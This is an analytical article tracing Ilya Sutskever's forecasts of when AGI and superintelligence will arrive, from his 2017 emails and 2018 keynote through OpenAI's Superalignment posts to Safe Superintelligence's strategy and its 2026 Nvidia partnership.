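# Ilya Sutskever's statements on when AGI will arrive, from OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence

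## What did Sutskever mean by AGI, and how near did he say it was before 2023?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who took his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky wrote the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and Sutskever worked at Google until the end of 2015, when he left to co-found OpenAI, where he was research director and then chief scientist. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts that he took part in the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left in 2024 and founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

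While at OpenAI, Sutskever often told audiences that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come and might come soon, but he avoided giving dates in public. His most specific forecast from that period is in a private email from July 2017, which OpenAI published more than seven years later.

### AGI, superintelligence, pre-training and scaling

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sutskever usually set the bar higher. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview, he spoke of computers becoming "as smart or smarter than humans in every single way". The difference matters for forecasts. A machine could meet the charter's test and still fail at plenty of things that people do, so AGI in the charter's sense should arrive no later than AGI in his, and he seldom said which bar a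 remark about timing referred to. (By November 2025, when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had moved the goal again, to a system that learns as well as a person does.)

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. On Voices in AI, Sutskever argued that a corporation such as Google, as a single entity, already far exceeds the abilities of any one person, and that a big network of smarter-than-human computers would likewise be a superintelligence. If he is right, getting from AGI to superintelligence would require more machines but no new discoveries.

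Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Sutskever explained it in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). The program reads a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next word, and then adjusts the connections between its artificial neurons to make its later predictions more accurate. Over a vast body of text, it learns whatever improves its predictions. His example was a mystery novel, in which a system must have followed the plot to predict the name that the detective is about to announce on the last page.

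Scaling means enlarging a model, its data and its computing power while keeping the method largely the same. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of its connections) and learned from about 40 billion tokens, or word fragments. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Sutskever gave his main talk on timing before either model was public.

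### The keynote of November 2018

Sutskever gave a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference on 9 November 2018. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, he said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility".

He began his argument with measurements of recent progress. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, the error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016. In English-to-French translation, the best systems' scores rose from 37 to 45 between 2014 and 2018 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations. Programs that learn by trial and error had beaten professional players at Go and the video game Dota 2, and other programs could generate convincing photographs. Sutskever attributed much of this progress to computing power. The amount that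 researchers used to train neural networks had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years, or doubled about every four months.

He then argued that an expert's feeling that some ability was out of reach was poor evidence, because deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through 'insurmountable' barriers". Computing power was also still growing. He therefore asked researchers to start working immediately on the risks of AGI: goals that its builders specify wrongly, malicious use, and an economic boom that leaves most people no better off.

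The figures come from tasks with a clear score and either plentiful data or unlimited practice games. None of them measures whether a system can cope with work unlike anything in its training, which is the "general" part of AGI. Unsupervised learning (learning without labeled examples), robustness, reasoning and abstraction all remained open problems, and we can't estimate from the trends how long they would take to solve. In reply, Synced cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who held that deep learning is one tool among many and unlikely to produce AGI alone. If Marcus is right, results could keep improving on every measure in the talk without AGI arriving. The growth in computing also came partly from buying more chips and linking them together, and another six years at that pace would have meant another 300,000-fold increase.

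The argument supports a more modest claim, that nobody was entitled to be confident AGI was far away. This is close to what Sutskever said. By calling near-term AGI a "serious possibility", he was asking people to prepare for it, but he gave no date or probability and did not define "near term". When the stakes are high enough, even a small probability justifies preparation. Synced quotes the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, who suggested that 3 percent would be enough to motivate research. Someone who put the chance of AGI within ten years at 5 percent could have agreed with Sutskever's sentence, and so could someone who put it at 60 percent. The fact that AGI did not arrive in the years after 2018 therefore does not by itself make the sentence wrong.

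### "Tens of years"

A few months later, in an interview for Voices in AI, he sounded much less urgent. The interview dates from 2019, since he mentions GPT-2 as a recent release. He said smarter-than-human computers would arrive in "some number of years, something [like] tens of years, it's unknown". The host, Byron Reese, remarked that Elon Musk expected AGI in five years and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng in five hundred. Sutskever answered that no one knows how long it will take, because no one knows what problems lie ahead. Near the end, he placed smarter-than-human computers "in the far future, many years or decades away".

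The two statements are consistent as claims about probability. A forecaster who gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within a decade, but thinks it will more likely than not take more than thirty years, can truthfully say both that near-term AGI is a serious possibility and that AGI may be decades off.

Sutskever made both points together in footage that the Guardian released in November 2023 as *Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world*. He says there is some probability that AGI will happen pretty soon and some that it will take much longer, but the chance of "soon" is "high enough that we should take it seriously". According to the Guardian's description, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, the filmmaker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded the conversations between 2016 and 2019 for a documentary called *iHuman*. NDLA's *iHuman*, a Norwegian teaching page, gives 2019 as the year of that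 documentary. The Guardian film is easy to misdate because the editors added news reports about ChatGPT, but the remarks belong with the keynote and the podcast. They are the best statement of what he was telling the public in those years.

Sutskever's emphasis still shifted a good deal. "The far future" is an odd phrase for him to use when he had just urged a hall of AI researchers to take the near term seriously. The most likely explanation is that he was addressing different audiences. The researchers tended to dismiss AGI, whereas Reese was asking whether superintelligence was science fiction.

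### The forecast in the emails

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI's replies to it, made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In some of them, Sutskever touches on timing without giving a date for AGI. In a 2016 email published in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he wrote that it would make sense to be less open "as we get closer to building AI". In February 2016, after Musk complained that the field was slow to work out how machines could form concepts, Sutskever replied that several problems stood in the way of human-level AI and that "we lack key ideas".

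Sutskever gave a timeline in his email of 12 July 2017 to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose the thread of slower experiments, so hardware limits what they can discover. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four to five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times in all. (In the documentary footage he also speaks of computers for neural networks becoming perhaps 100,000 times faster in a small number of years.) He thought that in "as little as four years" a single overnight experiment would use so much computing that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take two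 to four more years, with software agents competing against one another in a simulation.

Counting from the date of the email, the computing would arrive in mid-2021 at the earliest, and AGI two to four years later, between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Sutskever was firmer about the algorithm than about the hardware. He gave the hardware date as a best case, with the words "as little as", but wrote without a hedge that finding the algorithm "will actually happen" within the further two to four years, although he acknowledged in the same email that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". He reasoned that people had found the right methods before when they had fast enough computers.

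Sutskever was asking for money in the message, and a short timeline helped his case. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he estimated that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware. Brockman was also describing a fundraising pitch when he wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018 that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". Brockman claimed only that AGI by early 2028 was possible.

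The 2017 emails contain shorter forecasts as well, and these give some idea of how well calibrated he was:

- On 12 June he expected to solve the one-on-one version of Dota 2 in a month. OpenAI's program beat the world's best players on 11 August, so he was about a month out.
- In the same update he promised at least one of three feats with a robot hand within six months: solving a Rubik's cube, spinning a pen, or rotating a pair of Chinese balls. In December 2018 Altman was still listing demonstrations of all three as plans for the following quarter.
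- On 12 July he expected to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network, by the end of August. Robustness was still an open problem at the time of the keynote, sixteen months later.
- Within three years, he wrote, robotics "should be completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and programs should consistently win programming competitions. In January 2020, six months before that deadline, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that really good code and proofs of really hard theorems were what would impress him, which implies that he had not yet seen them.

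Sutskever was usually right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon, especially on more open-ended problems. AGI is the most open-ended item on the list, so even in 2017 there was strong reason to doubt the window of 2023 to 2025.

### How many ideas were missing?

Sutskever's other statements up to 2022 bear on timing less directly, through his view of what still stood between deep learning and AGI.

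In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018), a lecture for an MIT course on AGI, Sutskever said that a computer that does anything better than a human "will happen", because the brain is physical, but he put the date only at "soon or, you know, whenever". He also offered what he called a speculative argument about speed. OpenAI's Dota program had gone from random play to world champion in about five months through self-play, in which copies of a program train against each other, so each always faces an equally strong opponent. He argued that if general intelligence can emerge in a society of such agents, and if the Dota experience carries over, their competence should rise very fast. He said the biggest open question was how agents that learn this way could then solve useful tasks that people set from outside. Even if both conditions hold, the argument doesn't address when the rapid rise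 would begin.

In the question period, Sutskever predicted more accurately that simply training bigger and deeper language models would "go surprisingly far". He added that something fundamental was still missing, because developers train a model and then freeze it, even though the learning is "where the magic really happens".

By January 2020, he was describing the remaining gap to human-level intelligence as small. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that building it would take deep learning "plus maybe another small idea", though a moment later he said "some ideas", including self-play. He gave no date for AGI. When asked how hard human-level language and vision were, he agreed that nobody would solve them completely in the next three months, but said that beyond that "my guess would be as good as yours".

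That sounds closer to AGI than the several unsolved problems in his 2016 email, but the number of missing ideas is a poor guide to timing, since one idea can take a month or thirty years. His account of GPT-3 on Clearer Thinking shows how much difference one idea can make. Before the transformer, a network design from late 2017, the networks that researchers used for text could make good use of about a hundred words at a time. GPT-3, which uses the transformer, could handle two thousand.

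On 9 February 2022 (the date given in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Be “Slightly Conscious”?*, 2022), Sutskever posted on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". Al-Sibai reported in *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious* that the post angered a number of researchers. The post is a guess about whether existing systems have experiences, and it contains no forecast. A system could have experiences without being able to do a person's job.

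That October, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Greenberg asked him on Clearer Thinking whether scaling had a limit. Sutskever said it was "undeniable that we will go extremely far" but expected some gaps to remain. He suggested that a much larger GPT would probably still lose to the world chess champion unless someone had put a lot of high-quality chess data online. He added that people choose what they learn from far more carefully than a GPT does, and probably learn faster. He also allowed that the brain might be doing something better than artificial networks do. Neuroscientists had needed a network with 100,000 connections to imitate a single biological neuron, and if that much detail matters, he said, human-level intelligence will take more computing than people had guessed. In 2017 he had expected the necessary computing to be ready in as little as four years.

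## What did he and OpenAI say about timing from 2023 until he left?

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, interviewers began asking Sutskever outright when AGI would arrive, and he repeatedly declined to give a date. The time spans from these years come from three OpenAI posts, published in 2023, that he signed or contributed to. They say only that superintelligence, or something close to it, could arrive "this decade" or within ten years.

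### "I hesitate to give you a number"

On 27 March 2023 Dwarkesh Patel released his first interview with Sutskever, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. Patel asked how long AI would be hugely valuable, "on the scale of airplanes", without yet being AGI. Sutskever expected "a good multi-year chunk of time". He thought it might feel like only a year or two in hindsight, because the last years would be much bigger than the earlier ones. When Patel pressed him, he said this was the same as asking when AGI would come, and added, "I hesitate to give you a number".

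One reason he gave was that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He had done so in the 2017 emails. Later in the interview he recalled making aggressive predictions and bets around 2016 and 2017, and said that "maybe I believed them only 50% on the inside". He didn't mention the email that put AGI between 2023 and 2025, but it dates from the same period. If the remark applies to that email, he was much less sure than he sounded when he told Musk that finding the algorithm "will actually happen".

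He compared OpenAI's models to a self-driving Tesla. The car looks as if it can do everything, but it still has a long way to go on reliability, and he thought language models might be in a similar position.

Patel then asked what share of GDP would come from AI by 2030. Sutskever answered that "my error bars are in log scale", and that he could imagine either a huge percentage or a disappointingly small one. An ordinary error bar adds and subtracts the same amount, as in 5 percent plus or minus 2 points. On a log scale, it multiplies and divides by the same factor. As an illustration, with figures that are not his, take a central guess of 2 percent that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The range then runs from 0.2 percent to 20 percent, which is about twice the share that manufacturing has in the American economy. (Talking about OpenAI's revenue later on, he said that a forecaster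 without data would have error bars of "100x in each direction". For a share of GDP, that would rule out almost nothing.)

The remark is about GDP, not the date of AGI. AI's share of the economy also depends on how fast businesses adopt it and how far its price falls, so someone who knew exactly when AGI would arrive could still be very unsure of the percentage.

If the share did turn out small, Sutskever said, the most likely reason would be unreliability: "you still have to look over the answers and double-check everything". For example, a hypothetical system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time, and a person who can't tell which jobs went wrong has to check them all. Sutskever was naming the weakest point in an optimistic view, and he said twice that he didn't expect this outcome.

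In 2017 Sutskever had thought that hardware limited what researchers could discover, but in the interview he said that "by and large hardware is just not an issue". He expected the current approach to go very far but thought it "quite likely" that AGI would take a somewhat different form. When Patel asked whether superhuman AI would need more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, he said a few were likely, but that people would find them obvious in hindsight. They also discussed scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts the next word. Sutskever believed that better prediction leads to better reasoning but called the link "complicated", so nobody can use scaling laws alone to predict when AGI will arrive.

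He also used a much lower standard for AGI with Patel than on Voices in AI, where he had spoken of computers smarter than people in every way. To show how ambiguous the term is, he said to Patel, "Your average college undergrad is an AGI, right?"

A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the lecturer Ravi Belani asked whether machines would ever overtake people in how fast they learn and adapt. Sutskever said yes, but "I don't know when it'll occur". When Belani suggested next month or next year, Sutskever replied that it could take "some number of years" or a disappointingly long time, and that it needed further advances. In November 2025 he would forecast something very close to this, a system that learns as well as a person, but in April 2023 he gave no specific number of years. He illustrated the gap between people and machines with calculus, which a person can learn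 from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, whereas a language model needs a very large number of math books.

He also told Belani that scaling would slow down. Progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had been quick partly because companies already owned data centers and only had to assign more of their machines to a single training run. After that they had to build new data centers, which takes time. He expected improvements elsewhere to keep progress "very robust". He also expected systems to be "much, much better" in five to ten years, a forecast almost anyone in the field would have agreed with.

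### "Could arrive this decade"

OpenAI was more willing to mention years. On 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which called it "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. (Sutskever had already compared superintelligence to a corporation in 2019.) They were arguing for an international inspection agency, and that argument required only that this timeline be possible.

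Sutskever used the same ten years when speaking for himself in an interview with the investor Sven Strohband, published on 17 July. He asked listeners to imagine "fast forwarding some number of years, a decade let's say", and to think how powerful AI would be by then. The decade was a round number for a thought experiment. A note with the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* dates the recording to 6 July or later. But Sutskever mentions a post, published the day before he spoke, that proposed an international organization. This fits the May post much better, so he probably spoke around 23 May.

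On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a program for keeping superintelligent AI under human control, to be led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote, "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade." Their goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over those four years.

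In the July post, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", which is as weak a claim as "serious possibility" in the 2018 keynote. They didn't write that it "will probably arrive this decade", which would have meant a chance above 50 percent. OpenAI had used stronger language in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Readers can check a statement like that against events. The South China Morning Post reported that Leike and Sutskever had "predicted" that superintelligence "could" arrive this decade, and many readers probably remembered "predicted" rather than "could".

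In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever explained that they were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, so they chose to prepare for superintelligence, the harder case, instead of AGI. Planning for superintelligence did not mean they were forecasting that it would arrive soon.

The research plan is better evidence of what they thought feasible. They planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. To finish by July 2027 under this plan, OpenAI would have needed an AI that could do a human researcher's job before then. They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that success was not guaranteed, so this isn't a forecast either, but they must have thought such an AI was possible by then.

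We can't infer Sutskever's own odds from any of this. He presumably believed what he signed, but he signed it with a colleague, on behalf of a company, in a post that was also a recruitment notice, and a claim as weak as "could" is consistent with almost any private estimate.

### "Feel the AGI"

People who think Sutskever expected AGI very soon often point to his slogan, "feel the AGI." Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported on it in The Atlantic in November 2023, and Willison's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* noted at the time that their article drew on Hao's research for a book. Employees told them that Sutskever constantly urged colleagues to "feel the AGI" and led a chant of the words at the company's 2022 holiday party. Staff made a "feel the AGI" emoji for their chat program. At a leadership retreat, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. Hao and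 Warzel interpreted the slogan to mean that OpenAI was on the verge of reaching its ultimate goal.

The chant gives no date or probability, so later events can't disprove it. A research leader might use it to raise morale whether he thought AGI was two years away or twenty. About three months after the party, Sutskever refused to give Patel a number and warned him that optimists get the timing wrong.

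Fortune (2025) cites Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed some 90 current and former employees. According to people who were there, Sutskever told his scientists in 2023 that "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", because governments would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. Entering the bunker would be optional. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about a "rapture". Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, drawing on The Atlantic's extract of the book, quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not the person to have "the finger on the button for AGI".

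The bunker remark only makes sense if the scientists in the room would still be working at OpenAI when AGI arrived, and the worry about Altman makes most sense if AGI would arrive while he was in charge. Together they suggest that Sutskever expected AGI within perhaps ten or twenty years. But both remarks come from other people's memories, and he may have been partly joking about the bunker.

### Autumn 2023

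Sutskever also gave no date in his TED talk that autumn, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. He said that "the day will come" when computers are smarter than people, and that the strange gaps in current chatbots were temporary. He described AGI as a system that people can teach to do anything he or someone else can do. This definition is based on learning, and is closer to his 2025 goal than to the economic test in OpenAI's charter. He added that after AGI arrives, it could work on the next generation of AGI, which might bring growth like that of the Industrial Revolution "on a shorter timescale".

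He predicted that as AI companies saw from each generation of AI how dramatic AGI would be, people would "start to act in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". He expected competitors to share technical information about safety and thought governments might do the same. His examples were the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that leading AI companies had just set up, and OpenAI's charter pledge to join a rival that was far ahead.

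Self-interest also gives a company that comes to believe AGI will be immensely powerful more reason to build it first, and Sutskever didn't explain why the wish to cooperate would be stronger. The pledge is also in some doubt. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation in which Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded its rival Anthropic, recalled finding a provision in the company's deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman says he doesn't remember this. If Amodei is right, OpenAI could not have kept its pledge without Microsoft's consent, and this had been true for years when Sutskever cited the pledge as evidence.

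In October, Sutskever also gave MIT Technology Review a long interview about his new focus, how to stop a superintelligence from going rogue. In the Fortune article *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, Mollman (2023) wrote that Sutskever believed superintelligence could come within ten years. Mollman did not quote Sutskever on this, and the timeframe matches the one in OpenAI's May post, so the article is poor evidence that Sutskever had a separate personal forecast.

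In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other members of OpenAI's board to remove Altman as chief executive, but within days he expressed regret and supported Altman's return. He testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

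### What happened to Superalignment

In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on the same problem. The company wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants*: "We believe superintelligence could arrive within the next 10 years." The July wording had covered the years to about 2030, and this one ran to the end of 2033. The later date need not mean that OpenAI expected a delay, because anyone who thinks superintelligence could arrive by 2030 must also think it could arrive by 2033. OpenAI lists Sutskever as one of eighteen contributors, but he may have had little to do with the final text. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites sources who said that Sutskever played no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving.

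Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised computing power and managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. According to one of them, nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, puts the real share at 1 to 2 percent. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman, though one said the team had faced it from the start.

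OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm.

If OpenAI's leaders expected superintelligence by 2030 and believed their own statement that nobody knew how to control it, they had a strong reason to fund this research. Their low spending on it suggests that they did not act on the "this decade" forecast, or that products got chips first regardless of what they believed. The low spending is much weaker evidence about Sutskever's views, because he had made the problem his main research and, according to Kahn's sources, was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share of the chips.

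### The departure message

OpenAI (2024) announced on 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving. In his message, reproduced in Shacknews' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving the AI company*, he wrote, "I'm confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He said it would do so under the leadership of Altman, Brockman, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Jakub Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. Taken literally, this is firmer than anything in the 2023 posts, which used "could" rather than "will". But he gave no date, and the only hint of one is that he expected AGI while those people were still running the company.

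There are good reasons not to take the farewell message literally. People tend to be generous in such messages, and Kahn reports that OpenAI was making departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who broke them risked losing their vested shares. (Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.) Sutskever's stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to Reuters. He also testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence he expressed in 2024. He ended the message by saying he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him, which turned out to be SSI.

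## What did founding Safe Superintelligence imply about timing, and what has the company done since?

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024, five weeks after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). The founding statement on the company's website begins, "Superintelligence is within reach." Less than a year earlier, in the Superalignment announcement, Sutskever and Leike had written that superintelligence "seems far off now".

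The new wording sounds much more confident, but the founders gave no date. "Within reach" could mean that a good team would need three years, or only that people now know enough to make a serious attempt. The statement was also a job advertisement, ending with "Now is the time. Join us", so the founders had a reason to make superintelligence sound close. Few engineers would have joined a start-up that expected to need thirty years.

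### The straight shot

The founders described SSI as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI would sell nothing until it had built one, whereas OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT while it works toward AGI. SSI's founders planned to improve the system's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, without distraction from product cycles or short-term commercial pressure.

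Such a company depends on its investors' money until it succeeds, so the plan makes most sense if the wait is fairly short. An investor who wants 25 percent a year (an illustrative figure) and buys in at SSI's 2025 valuation of $32 billion needs the company to be worth about $98 billion after five years, $298 billion after ten and $2.8 trillion after twenty, ignoring any later sale of new shares. These figures assume success is certain. If the investor thinks the chance is one in four, the company has to be worth four times as much if it succeeds. Someone who believes superintelligence would be worth many trillions could still accept a twenty-year wait, but most venture funds have to pay back their own investors after about ten.

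Investors can sometimes profit before there is a product, though. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in April 2025, while it had nothing to sell, and an early backer who found a buyer could have made a large profit. A company can therefore pursue a straight shot to superintelligence for a long time if new investors keep believing in it. The founders also had a reason for the plan that doesn't depend on timing, since a lab without customers is under less pressure to release something unsafe. So the plan suggests that they hoped for superintelligence within perhaps a decade, but it is weak evidence that they expected it that soon.

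The company came closest to a public timeline in September 2024, when it raised its first $1 billion. The Verge Today's *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* reports that Gross, then SSI's chief executive, told Reuters there would probably be no product for a few years. Superintelligence was the only product SSI planned, so his remark seems to rule it out before about 2026, but doesn't indicate how much later he expected it.

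### Peak data

In a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 13 December 2024, Sutskever predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". The conference was honoring a paper on translation that he had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

He argued that computing power keeps growing, thanks to better chips, better algorithms and larger data centers, but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached peak data.

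Developers need more text for pre-training as their computing power grows. The computing that a training run needs is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. By a common rule of thumb, the best use of extra computing power is to increase both by the same factor, so a developer with 100 times as much computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If computing power grows fourfold each year, the text has to double each year, and after five years the developer needs 32 times as much as at the start. The amount of good writing on the internet grows more slowly than that. Once the text runs out, a developer can still enlarge the model or train on the same text again, but each further step brings a smaller improvement.

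Sutskever mentioned three things that might come next: agents, which carry out tasks on their own; synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI; and using more computing power while a model works out its answer, as OpenAI's o1 model had begun to do. He presented these as things other people were already trying, and didn't say which would work. In the longer term, he expected superintelligent systems that really act as agents, reason, and understand things from limited data. He told the audience that he was not saying how or when this would happen.

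He returned to this argument in his November 2025 interview with Patel, saying that data is "very clearly finite". After pre-training as it was then done, he expected companies to turn to a "souped-up" version of it, to reinforcement learning, "or maybe something else". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and training makes the successful steps more likely. He had gathered from Twitter that companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. It needs a lot of computing power because each attempt is long and teaches the model relatively little. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but doubted it would transform everything.

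The data argument is sound, but it applies only to pre-training on internet text, so it is little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive. A developer who learns more from each page can keep improving with the same internet, and Sutskever acknowledged in the same interview that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models. The end of pre-training need not delay superintelligence if substitutes such as reinforcement learning work well, but it could delay it by many years if they don't. Sutskever also gave no date for the end of pre-training.

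### The Toronto speech

On 6 June 2025, Sutskever accepted an honorary degree from the University of Toronto. He told the graduates that AI will one day do all the things people can do, "not just some of them, but all of them." His reason, much the same as the one he gave at MIT in 2018, was that the brain is a biological computer.

He cited only other people's estimates, telling the graduates that some say three years and some say five or ten, and that it is hard to predict the future. He added that AI would keep improving "slowly but surely, or maybe not so slowly".

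In Toronto, Sutskever was as certain as ever that AI would match people, but no more specific about when. If he is right about the brain, such a machine is possible, but it was just as possible in 1950, when nobody was close to building one.

### "Maybe"

In November 2025, Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot. Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, in which companies have to make difficult trade-offs to keep up with competitors. But he gave two reasons SSI might change its plan.

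One reason was practical: "if timelines turned out to be long, which they might". This confirms that the plan depended at least partly on timelines being short. It is unusual for the head of a company with no revenue to say this publicly. The remark fits the forecast of 5 to 20 years that he gave later in the conversation.

The other reason was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Sutskever said an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". He had come to give this reason more weight over the past year, and said that this might affect the company's plans. Patel also argued that engineers made airplanes and the Linux operating system safer mostly by putting them into use and fixing what went wrong. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even under the straight-shot plan, so the only question was what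 SSI should release first.

This second reason has nothing to do with timing, so if SSI does release an early model, we can't conclude that Sutskever now expects a longer wait.

### Did SSI have enough computing power?

The timeline also depends on whether a small company can find out if its ideas work. Patel pointed out that other labs had far more computing power and asked how SSI could tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer.

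Sutskever answered that he and his co-authors had built AlexNet on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper had used more than 64, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. SSI had raised $3 billion by that point. He said its rivals had raised far more but spent much of it on running their models for customers, on engineers and salespeople, and on research into product features, which left them with a budget for pure research much closer to SSI's. He concluded that SSI had enough to convince "ourselves and anyone else" that its approach was correct.

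Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers. If SSI spread its $3 billion over three years, it would have $1 billion a year for everything. Sutskever said that OpenAI divides its research among many more projects and kinds of data, so no single project gets the full amount. That is plausible, but a lab that spends five or six times as much can run several projects as large as SSI's whole program.

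The historical examples are also all ideas that succeeded. Researchers know that two processors were enough for AlexNet because AlexNet worked, but many other ideas did well in small experiments and failed in larger ones. Patel made a similar point, that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with increasing computing power, and Sutskever agreed. His case is therefore stronger for discovering an idea than for proving that it works. He also accepted that more computing power helps in building the best possible system, so even by his account SSI would need much more of it before it could finish.

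### The Nvidia deal

On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that gives it access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. In the joint release (NVIDIA, 2026), Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". In a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI promised ten times the computing power within 12 months and said, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Sutskever himself commented, "Time to scale that SSI."

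This doesn't contradict what he had told Patel eight months earlier. He had separated the computing power a lab needs to test an idea from the larger amount it needs to build the best system, and he was now saying that SSI had done enough testing. But SSI has published no results that would let outsiders check this. Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to the research, according to the release, which is some evidence that the work is promising. However, Nvidia also sells the chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would probably return the money by buying them.

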